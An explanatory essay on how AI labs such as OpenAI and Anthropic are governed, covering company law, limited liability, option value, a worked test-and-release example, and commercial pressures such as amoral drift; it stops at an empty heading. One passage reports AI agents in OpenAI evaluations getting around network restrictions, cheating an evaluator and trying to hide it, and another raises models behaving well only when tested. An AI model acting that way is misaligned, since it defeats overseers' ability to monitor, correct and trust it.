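# Governing AI labs under uncertainty, and why their corporate structures can fail under commercial pressure

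## Who decides in a company, and what is different about an AI lab?

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of the largest, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), chose not to organize as ordinary businesses. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still oversees its commercial arm. Anthropic is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter and a trust that elects most of its directors. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) traces both choices to the worry that a lab run only for profit will make unsafe choices whenever they bring in more money. Whether such structures can hold when safety is expensive depends on some company law and a little economics, most of which applies to any company.

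### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders put money into a company and own whatever remains after it has paid everyone else. In Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, they elect the directors, vote on a few major matters such as a merger or a change to the charter, and can sue directors who breach their duties. The board of directors has legal authority over everything else. In practice, a board meets several times a year, hires and fires the chief executive, approves budgets and big contracts, and leaves the rest to the executives. At an AI lab, the executives therefore make most of the decisions that affect safety, such as which model to train, how long to test it, and when to release it. The board can overrule any of these decisions if it learns of them in time.

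In start-ups, the investors usually sit on the board themselves. According to Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, usually ask for board seats and for preferred shares, which carry privileges such as a veto over certain corporate actions. The board still answers to the shareholders, but the venture firms often hold most of the votes. At the start-up NetScaler, one venture firm ended up with 60 percent of the company and the founder with 3 percent. If a company does badly and has to raise money on worse terms, the new investors may appoint their own board.

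Directors have a fiduciary duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, those interests ultimately mean the shareholders' financial return. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, directors and controlling shareholders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, adopted a defensive share scheme to protect the site's community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck the scheme down in 2010, reasoning that because they had chosen a for-profit form, they could not defend a policy that openly set shareholder value aside.

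The Craigslist case is unusual because the directors were so frank. Courts ordinarily apply the business judgment rule, under which a judge presumes that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and for the company's benefit. The judge won't second-guess them unless the person suing can show a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross carelessness. A board is therefore quite safe in court whether it releases a product on time or delays it for three months because it believes a disaster would cost more later. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that the rule gives safety-minded managers significant leeway, but that other legal and non-legal norms and practices push them back toward profit.

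Directors also have a duty of oversight. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have expected them to make a good-faith effort to set up reporting that brings serious legal violations to the board's attention. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to extend that duty to the failure of Citigroup's directors to see the danger in subprime mortgages, because it regarded the danger as a business risk. A judge would probably view a hazardous AI capability that breaks no law as a business risk too.

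### External harm and limited liability

An external harm, which economists call a negative externality, falls on people other than those who profit from the activity. The textbook case is a factory that pollutes a river. The usual legal remedy is to make the polluter pay, which works fairly well as long as the polluter has the money. Limited liability caps what victims can recover, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. Once the company's assets run out, the remaining victims go unpaid.

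Suppose a company worth $100 million is deciding whether to release a product. The release has a 95 percent chance of earning $50 million and a 5 percent chance of earning nothing and doing $2 billion of damage to strangers. Counting everybody, the expected result is a loss of $52.5 million (0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 2,000). But the owners can lose only the $100 million the company is worth, so their expected result is a gain of $42.5 million (0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100). In general, if the harm H has probability p and exceeds the company's value V, the owners escape an expected cost of p × (H − V). Here that is $95 million, the difference between the two results. This gap exists even if a court holds the company liable for all the damage. It also doesn't require anyone to behave badly, since directors loyal to their shareholders would release the product.

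Harm that a company does to others can also hurt many of its own shareholders, since pension and index funds own shares in companies across the economy. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, sued its directors, arguing that they should weigh the damage its platforms did to investors' other holdings. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company.

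### Four legal forms

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who work to earn them a return. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, both have this structure, though their founders keep control through shares with extra votes. The structure helps companies raise money and gives shareholders, whose money is at stake, a reason to watch the directors, but people outside the company whom it might harm have no vote.

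A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn a surplus but has to spend it on its stated purpose, and its board typically chooses its own successors. The directors therefore don't answer to shareholders, but the organization also can't raise money by selling shares. OpenAI found that donations fell well short of what its research cost, so it created a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that a nonprofit lab may have trouble hiring the best researchers, may be too cautious about useful inventions, and has nobody outside the board to correct it. A nonprofit can also own an ordinary business, as is common in Denmark. Most studies McDonnell and Rozenshtein reviewed found that such businesses do about as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on their social performance, but it is mildly favorable.

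A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors, under a Delaware statute of 2013, must balance three things: the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, sets out these duties for its own directors. Anthropic's stated benefit is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The statute does not rank the three interests, and it protects a director whose decision was informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that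 is less. People the company might harm have no claim under the statute. Delaware courts have decided almost no cases applying the balancing duty, so it is unclear how lopsided a balance they would tolerate. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think a company could use the public's interests as a pretext and meet little resistance. They seem right that the law does little to force directors to serve the public, but it does more to protect directors who choose to. A PBC director who gives up profit for safety has a far better defense than Newmark and Buckmaster had.

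The fourth form, the purpose trust, is not a company. In any trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the trust document directs, usually for named people who can sue if the trustees fail to do so. A purpose trust serves an aim and has no such people to enforce it, so judges traditionally refused to recognize most purpose trusts unless they were charitable. Delaware now permits them by statute and allows the trust document to name an enforcer. A purpose trust can affect how a company is governed if it holds voting shares. In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, put all its voting shares into one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that pays nothing and generally carries the right to elect a majority of the board. Unlike PBC status, which changes what directors must consider, a trust or a controlling nonprofit changes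 who picks them, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein regard the power to pick directors as the heart of governance.

### Managing a risk and governing it

Risk management means estimating a risk and reducing it. A lab manages a risk when its researchers measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon, then train the model to refuse such requests. Risk governance is the set of rules on who assesses a risk, who may challenge the assessment, who decides how to respond, and who can stop the activity. The power to halt is the authority to stop or delay a model's training, use or release.

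Good risk management can coexist with bad risk governance. On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching because cold weather might stiffen the rubber seals. They were right about the danger, but their managers, under pressure from NASA, withdrew the advice, and seven astronauts died the next day. A better estimate of the seals' behavior might have helped, but the engineers' bigger problem was that they had no power to stop the launch.

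The reverse also happens, when a board has clear authority to halt a product but never learns that there is a reason to use it.

### What sets AI labs apart

Many companies can harm outsiders, but AI labs are unusual, first of all, in how much money they need. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion over nine months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its net loss over the nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to financing agreements, so the operating result is a better guide to its finances. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, when it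 bought extra computing at short notice.

Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its losses. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amended filing of November 10 put the company's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing and running as far as 2045. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than the $68 billion in revenue that four quarters at the third-quarter rate would bring in. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent, by value, of the $630 billion of contracts detailed in the first version of the filing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that its customers can leave whenever they like. If Anthropic held back a model for safety,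 it would interrupt its sales but still owe most of these bills.

Anthropic does have large cash reserves. According to Tully, it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it listed. On November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that its initial public offering (IPO) and a simultaneous private sale had raised about $119.5 billion before costs, with a small part of the proceeds going to existing shareholders. Buyers in the private sale took $26 billion of non-voting shares. They included Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, companies that supply Anthropic, compete with it, or do both.

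OpenAI's financial position is harder to see because it has filed for its own IPO confidentially, so outsiders rely on press accounts of what it tells investors. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported the filing and gave the company's valuation as $852 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) put the operating loss at more than $10.9 billion. On those figures, the company spends over two dollars for each dollar it takes in. Its computing commitments through 2030 come to $750 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), but that number is best treated as approximate because OpenAI has published no filing to check it against.

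Labs also depend on a small number of people whom any competitor would readily hire. For-profit rivals can offer them more money or, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein note, the chance to build bigger systems sooner, which attracts even engineers who worry about the risks. In November 2023, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed. A steel company that falls out with its workforce still has its mill. A lab would still have its models and computing contracts, but it might have almost nobody left who could improve the models or use the computing power.

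AI labs are also in a race. If one lab slows down and the others do not, it loses customers and staff while the public gains little safety. Anthropic's managers appear to agree. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI systems help build their successors, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also infers from it that Anthropic will not slow its development alone.

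Finally, the possible harm may far exceed the company's value. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the IPO price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. A company worth that much could pay for the more common harms, such as bad medical advice or a defamatory answer, so limited liability hardly matters for them. It matters for extreme harms, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein say include AI helping someone develop a weapon of mass destruction. In 2020 the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, more than ten times Anthropic's value at listing. Victims of an engineered pandemic on that scale could not collect even the $1.5 trillion, because most of it reflects hopes about future sales that would not survive the event. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*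 (Nolan, 2026) reported that the draft prospectus included the fear that AI could end humanity, which no damages could compensate for.

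## Why would governance matter more when the risk is poorly understood?

A poorly understood risk is a possible harm whose probability or size nobody can estimate with confidence. One view is that a company needs good governance most while the risk is still poorly understood. A natural alternative is to do more research first and leave the arguments about boards and committees until the results come in. The case for governing early starts with well-understood risks, because they need surprisingly little governance.

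### Known odds and unknown odds

Some of a champagne maker's bottles burst every year. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) uses this case to show that a loss with known odds is hardly a problem, because over enough bottles the breakages become a fixed cost that the maker covers in the price.

When a known risk falls on outsiders, a government can make the company pay for it through a tax or liability, or set a fixed rule, such as a limit on how much of a chemical a factory may release. The rule is needed when the harm would be too large for the company to pay for. Neither method depends much on who runs the company, because a reckless director faces the same charge as a timid one, and an inspector can check the limit without trusting either.

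Knight kept the word "risk" for cases like the bottles. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can measure the odds, usually because there are no similar cases to count. The release of a new and more capable AI model is much closer to uncertainty, and insurers seem to agree. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from the policies they sell to companies.

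People still make decisions when they don't know the odds. Knight observed that a person facing a single decision turns an opinion into something like odds and acts on it as on any other probability. But two competent people's estimates of a risk can differ by a factor of fifty, with no record of past cases to show which is closer, and the company will act on the estimate of whoever has the authority to decide.

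This makes the choice of decision-maker important. Knight thought that the crucial decision in any large organization is "the selection of men to make decisions", because people can judge each other's judgment more accurately than they can judge the facts directly. He also assumed that whoever makes this final choice bears the consequences. In his corporation, shareholders who pick a bad manager lose their own money. But when a company can harm outsiders, shareholders who pick a reckless manager may get rich while the outsiders bear most of the losses. Knight's argument therefore shows why it matters who picks the decision-makers, but it gives outsiders no reason to rely on the owners' choice.

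When evidence is thin, the decision also depends more on who has the burden of proof. Robert Lund, Morton Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told the *Challenger* inquiry that his team was used to showing that a launch was safe. On the night before the disaster, they were trying to prove that it was unsafe. They had too little data on how the seals behaved in the cold to prove either. With plenty of data, it would usually not matter whether a launch required proof of safety or went ahead unless someone proved danger. When neither can be proved, the first rule delays the launch and the second allows it.

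The remaining element is the power to halt. After an ordinary accident, a court can order compensation and a regulator can tighten the rules for next time. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that people can control an irreversible decision only before making it. AI labs make some irreversible decisions. A lab can withdraw a model that customers reach through its own servers, but it can't take back a model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone has stolen them.

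### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, also in 1974, explained why irreversible choices deserve extra caution. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the result with the example of a planner who can develop a tract of wild land now, later or never. Development is permanent. The planner knows what development would bring in today, but not what the wild land will be worth later, since some plant growing there may turn out to be useful.

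Compare two planners who both leave the land alone for now. One will learn nothing new, so she has to choose its later use on averages. If P is the later benefit of preserving and D the later benefit of developing, she expects the larger of the two averages, max(E[P], E[D]). The other planner will find out P and D before she chooses. She expects E[max(P, D)], because she can pick the better use in each case. The average of the best choices is never lower than the best of the averages, so the difference between them,

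E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

is zero or more. This is the option value of waiting. A planner who develops at once gives it up, since nothing she learns afterwards can change what she has done.

Fisher and Hanemann estimated the option value for a partly invented case, based on a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They put the expected future benefits of development at $3.111 billion and those of preservation at only $0.763 billion. The option value was still $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop immediately only if the first-period benefits of development exceed those of preservation by at least that much.

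The result holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk, but only if she can learn something by waiting and can learn it without developing the land. A forest meets the second condition, because botanists can study the plants without anyone felling the trees. Whether AI meets it is disputed, and much of the case against delay depends on the claim that it doesn't.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to release a model. The release would bring a benefit of 10, in arbitrary units, and an accident would cause a harm of 1,000. The lab's experts think there is an 80 percent probability that the chance of an accident is 0.1 percent, and a 20 percent probability that it is 5 percent. The average chance is 1.08 percent, so the expected harm is 10.8. Releasing the model now therefore has an expected value of −0.8, compared with 0 for holding it back.

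Suppose the lab could first run a test that costs 1 and reveals the true chance. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the lab releases the model and gains 9 (10 − 1) before the cost of the test. If it is 5 percent, a release would yield −40 (10 − 50), so the lab halts and gets 0. After subtracting the cost of the test, the expected gain is 6.2 (0.8 × 9 − 1).

The test is worth running only because nobody knows whether the chance is 0.1 percent or 5 percent. If everyone had known it was 0.1 percent, releasing would have yielded 9, and the test would only have reduced that to 8. At a known 5 percent, the lab should have halted, but a fixed rule against such releases could have made it do so without the test.

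The test is also worth running only if somebody acts on the result. Suppose the person deciding whether to release the model keeps the full gain of 10 but bears 5 percent of the harm, because liability is limited or most victims never sue. In the bad case, that person expects to lose 2.5 instead of 50, which leaves a net gain of 7.5, and so releases the model whatever the test shows.

| Plan | Value to everyone together | Value to a decider who bears 5% of the harm |
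|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | −0.8 | 9.46 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then halt in the bad case | 6.2 | 6.96 |
| Test, then release whatever the result | −1.8 | 8.46 |

Left alone, this decider would skip the test. If a law required the test but left the decision with the lab, the decider would run it and release the model anyway, which is the worst of the four outcomes for everyone combined. The decider would halt in the bad case only if it bore more than 20 percent of the harm, and would choose to pay for the test only if it bore more than 30 percent. A company or a regulator could instead give the power to halt to someone with no share in the 10. In an earlier version of their model, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also found that compulsory testing was not enough by itself, but that adding liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap.

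The experts' 80 and 20 percent are guesses, but the case for testing doesn't depend much on them. Testing and then acting on the result is better than either releasing immediately or not releasing at all, as long as the probability of the bad case is between 2.5 and about 89 percent. People who disagree widely about the danger can therefore still agree to run the test.

### Incomplete knowledge

The lab in the example knows a good deal, including which accident to fear, how much damage it would do, and the two probabilities it might have. In *Keep it complex*, Stirling (2010) reserves the word "risk" for problems where experts can measure the odds, such as road safety or familiar diseases. Under uncertainty, in Knight's sense, they can't. Under ambiguity, experts disagree about what counts as a harm or what to compare the options with. Under ignorance, they don't know all the possible outcomes,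 as with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which had seemed inert and benign.

An AI lab can count how often a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, but it has no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate a rate. It can also reasonably ask both whether a model is safe and whether it is more dangerous than what competitors already sell, and could honestly conclude that the model is unsafe but no more dangerous than theirs.

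Stirling objects that expert advisers reduce all this to a single risk figure. He compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, one of the most mature fields of risk assessment. Many of the studies gave tiny margins of error or none at all, yet their results differed by orders of magnitude, and together they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. According to the STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, interested parties have strong incentives to choose the assumptions that produce the number they want. A lab that wants to release a model has the same incentive, and it usually does the first risk calculation itself.

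Stirling wants advisers to report the main competing views and the assumptions behind each, instead of negotiating one agreed answer. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee already publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons. Decision-makers then have to choose openly among the views, and others can hold them to account for the choice. Stirling also wants advisers to ask how reversible a path would be if it turned out to be a mistake. He acknowledges that this is difficult. He sat on a 2003 British review of genetically modified crops that set out its members' disagreements, and its minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career.

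*Coping with Complexity, Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Risk Governance* (Renn, Klinke and van Asselt, 2011) likewise treats governance as the basis for coping with risks that are complex, uncertain or ambiguous. Coping with such risks requires both better advice and somebody able to act on it.

### How little anyone knows about frontier AI

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, gives several reasons why the risks of the most advanced models are hard to assess. Many of these risks have no precedent, so any list of them probably leaves some out. Labs have little historical data and have to rely on forecasts. Their assessment methods are much less sophisticated than those used in nuclear power or aviation. New abilities can appear abruptly as models grow, and since nobody can test for every ability, some are discovered long after release. Users can also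 add abilities by training a model further or connecting it to other software. Even a well-run test may reveal little about how the model will behave in the real world.

Schuett also raised the possibility that models might one day recognize when they were being tested and behave well only then. Events in 2026 came close to this. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. That took about two months, even though OpenAI had better access to the evidence than anyone else.

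People inside the labs are open about how uncertain they are. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt the release of a model. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He added that these numbers were his subjective beliefs and that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

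Christiano was equally unsure about the timing. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to take over all of the company's AI research within 18 months, while he thought this could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. He expected that this automation might lead to a very rapid acceleration, but called the evidence very uncertain. He was more definite about the industry. He did not think it was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he included OpenAI in that judgment. He wrote that if people lose control of a superintelligent system, most of them could die. Even if his estimate of the risk for the coming year is ten times too high, the risk is still 1 in 250.

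Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. His estimate and Christiano's cover different events and periods, so both could be right. Other experts directly contradict each other. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about AI's threat to humanity, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such fears as overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, so an outsider can't settle the dispute by comparing credentials.

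### The costs of delay

A lab that waits gives up revenue, and its customers go without a useful product. In the worked example, the danger justifies the wait. But if the bad case had a probability of 5 percent instead of 20, testing would beat immediate release by only 1, and a modest loss from delay would make immediate release the better choice.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, disputes the assumption that people can learn about a technology without using it. If harms show up only in real use, delay postpones both the benefits and knowledge of the harms, and society should generally adopt AI faster, especially if it can reverse course. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to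 assess without a real market. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument in an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote. He accepted that the risks were real and argued that the only appropriate way to address them was "to ship product and learn".

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, society learns about the risks as time passes, however quickly it adopts the technology, and the best course is to adopt it gradually. So the two sides differ mainly over how people learn, and each may be right about different harms. Gans is convincing on cheating in schools, which nobody could study properly in a laboratory and which teachers can respond to once they see it. His argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the first evidence from real use might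 be a disaster that withdrawing the model would not undo.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose limited release as a compromise. A regulator would first decide whether a developer may release a system immediately or must try it on a limited group of users. If there is a trial, the regulator would use its results to permit a wider release or order a withdrawal. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, as a sign that companies will sometimes limit a release voluntarily.

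Caution can also have irreversible effects. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a government that postpones climate action, which avoids spending money it can't recover but lets the planet warm in the meantime. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* applies the same reasoning to regulation, arguing that governments have a reason to wait before writing rules because they rarely repeal them. These points count against permanent bans more than against a power to halt releases, since whoever halts a release can allow it the next day. But a lab that resumes after a six-month halt may not win back the customers and researchers it lost.

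It is also unclear how much the option value of waiting matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica that found it mattered considerably less than conventional valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. This evidence is sparse and doesn't concern AI, but it is consistent with the table above, in which a decider who ignores most of the harm to outsiders misuses even a perfect test.

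### What governance cannot supply

A committee can't know more about a risk than its scientists have found out, but somebody has to decide whether to release the model, so it matters who decides and which side has to prove its case. The OECD accepts that delaying the decision gains nothing if no further information can resolve the ignorance. In the worked example, a lab without a test can release the model for −0.8 or hold it back for 0, and waiting improves neither figure. Governance also affects how much a lab learns, because somebody has to pay for the tests, give the testers enough time, and make sure that a person with authority reads the results. In the OpenAI incident, engineers had seen warning signs two months before anyone understood them.

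Procedures can do harm by making people feel safe. Labs publish safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous abilities in a model to the safeguards it requires, and several promise to pause if the safeguards are inadequate. Schuett warns that because a pause would be so expensive, the people involved have strong incentives to find the safeguards adequate, and may come to treat the assessment as a formality. If the test in the worked example misses half of the bad cases, the plan's value falls from 6.2 to 2.2, which is still better than never releasing. If it misses more than 77.5 percent, the lab would do better never to release. A useless test can therefore lead a careful lab to release a model it would otherwise have held back, while still believing it has been careful.

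Poor understanding of the risk is a reason to check that the governance works. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact", and want labs to test theirs in front of independent observers. Schuett proposes that internal auditors tell the board how far it can trust the risk reports it receives. Both proposals could still produce false assurance if the observers or auditors check only superficially, but a failed test would be hard to explain away.

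Another problem with wide discretion is that the company ends up acting on the deciders' existing beliefs. Knight thought that people's confidence in their own judgment had little to do with how good it was, and when data are scarce, little happens to correct them. In the worked example, a decider who puts the probability of the bad case at 1 percent will release the model without testing it, even if she has to bear all the harm herself. A decider who puts it at 95 percent will never release the model and won't test it either, so neither finds out who was right.

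Guerreiro and colleagues model this problem by assuming that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. A tax on harm then fails, because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much of it and the regulator can't see how optimistic the developer is. Their trial-and-approval scheme works without the regulator knowing what the developer believes. But it replaces the developer's beliefs with the regulator's, which helps only if the regulator's are more accurate or less self-interested.

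A lab can also limit discretion by fixing the conditions for a halt in advance. Stock exchanges do this by setting how far prices must fall before trading stops, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that such rules only move the discretion to whoever defines the trigger and measures whether the company has reached it. That may still be an improvement, because people can argue about a trigger before they know which product it will delay.

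Another approach is to give several people a veto, as in a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. If five people each wrongly object to one in ten safe releases and miss half of the dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they will block 41 percent of safe releases and miss only 3 percent of dangerous ones. With the values in the worked example, the benefit of catching more dangerous releases outweighs the harm of blocking more safe ones. But five colleagues who read the same test report and own shares in the same company will often miss the same danger, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

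## How do commercial incentives defeat a structure built to resist them?

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave people who aren't investors the power to choose most of the board. That limits what shareholders can make the company do, but the company still needs money, staff and computing power, and still has rivals. Economists and lawyers have described several ways these pressures can weaken a company's commitments. Most can happen even if nobody breaks a rule and nearly everyone involved would rather keep the commitments.

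### Amoral drift

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, coined the term "amoral drift" for the gradual loss of a company's social commitments under market pressure. Their explanation starts with shareholders who care about harm to others. Suppose a company can earn $100 cleanly, or earn $150 and cause $60 of pollution damage. The clean option is better for society as a whole, by $100 to $90. A shareholder who counted more than five-sixths of the damage would vote for the clean option, because the damage would then outweigh the extra $50.

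Now a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy the company. The offer is above $100 and below $150, and the bidder announces that anyone who refuses to sell will have to accept a lower price once the takeover succeeds. Each shareholder decides alone. Suppose selling is worth 10 to one of them, and she would weigh the harm from the pollution at 1,000 if the decision were hers. With so many shareholders, her shares have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, so she counts the harm as 0.1 and sells. She would hold out only if that chance were above 1 in 100. The others reason the same way, so the takeover succeeds even if all of them would have preferred it to fail.

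The same people would reject the takeover in a vote. A single vote is as unlikely to be decisive as a single sale, but in a vote she gets the gain of 10 only if the takeover passes. She therefore weighs an expected gain of 0.001 against an expected harm of 0.1 and votes no. If she sells, the expected harm is still 0.1, but she gets the full 10 whatever the others do.

Nobody has a matching reason to push a company the other way, because a buyer who paid $150 for the polluting company and cleaned it up would own one that earns $100.

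The argument assumes that people feel responsible only for what they cause, and that they get no satisfaction from preventing harm. Hart and Zingales accept that shareholders would not sell if they followed Kant and refused to do what they wouldn't want everyone to do. The argument also requires an offer that leaves holdouts worse off, and American law has mostly removed that condition. Delaware courts have made such two-price offers very difficult, and the "poison pill", which lets a board dilute a hostile buyer's stake, in effect forces the buyer to win a vote first. Hart and Zingales concluded that the drift may be less serious than it once was. They think it continues because boards and fund managers wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximize shareholder value. Martin Shkreli cited such a duty after his company raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, although he could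 easily have defended a lower price as protecting the company's reputation.

A founder who wants to keep a company from harming outsiders can give herself shares with extra votes, or appoint a like-minded board that picks its own successors. Hart and Zingales warn that such a board also protects incompetent managers, which matters more in a business than in a charity that mostly gives money away. They prefer to let shareholders vote on major company policies, but this protects outsiders only if enough shareholders care about them.

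A nonprofit controls OpenAI, and Anthropic gave its founders a special share with 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes, so a hostile takeover is not a realistic threat to either lab. The original version of amoral drift therefore explains little about them. But the same reasoning applies wherever many people share responsibility for an outcome and each person's choice has little effect on it. For example, an engineer thinking of moving to a less careful lab can tell herself, usually correctly, that the lab will build the same model without her.

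### Superstakeholders

A lab that hasn't gone public has few shareholders, and most of them know the managers personally. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that the pressure on such a company comes mainly from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers whom it can't do without and who also own a share of its future profits. They have more leverage than ordinary investors, who can complain or sell their shares, because engineers can leave and a supplier can cut off the lab's computing power.

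Owning shares changes what employees want. Suppose a risky release has an 80 percent chance of doubling the share price and a 20 percent chance of bankrupting the company. An engineer who earns only a salary gains nothing if the release succeeds and loses her job if it fails. If she also holds $2 million in shares, they would be worth $3.2 million on average after the release, so she has a good reason to support it. She needn't worry much about losing her job either, because other labs would hire her. At OpenAI, a sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year, so an employee's stake had nearly tripled on paper.

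Microsoft was an investor in OpenAI and its supplier of computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. When the nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff and Microsoft pushed together for his return and got it within days. The episode showed that the people with the most power over the board had no formal right to overrule it. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests that the board, which had no shareholders to answer to, may not have sensed how staff and Microsoft would react. The chapter rightly presents this as speculation, because employees could also have acted out of loyalty to Altman or distrust of the board.

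OpenAI had also capped its investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that caps restrain the investors who matter most. Big technology companies often invest to get early access to a lab's technology or to sell the lab cloud computing, and a cap on dividends doesn't limit either benefit. He adds that a cap can work against safety. Many safety measures cost money now and pay off much later, and owners with less to gain from the distant future are less willing to fund them.

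The obvious way to avoid creating superstakeholders is to pay people in cash, but start-ups seldom have enough, and banks are reluctant to lend to them. Anthropic has the cash, but its engineers would probably still expect shares because competitors offer them. A company could instead grant shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals over, say, three years. Whoever measures safety would then also set everyone's pay. According to the chapter, an outside body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be more trustworthy in that role than a board that might itself be drifting. Some harms may also take more than three years to appear, but few employees would accept a much longer wait.

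Legal scholars have also proposed special kinds of debt. A company wouldn't have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it met its social goals. Another type is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would reduce the stakes of all existing owners. Both would make drifting from the mission expensive for the people pressing for it, but few investors would lend tens of billions of dollars on such terms.

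Employees and suppliers can put commercial pressure on a lab even when their votes are restricted. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and its employees have a class of shares that votes only on certain matters, but an engineer can still resign and a supplier can still demand tough terms.

### Money and computing power in installments

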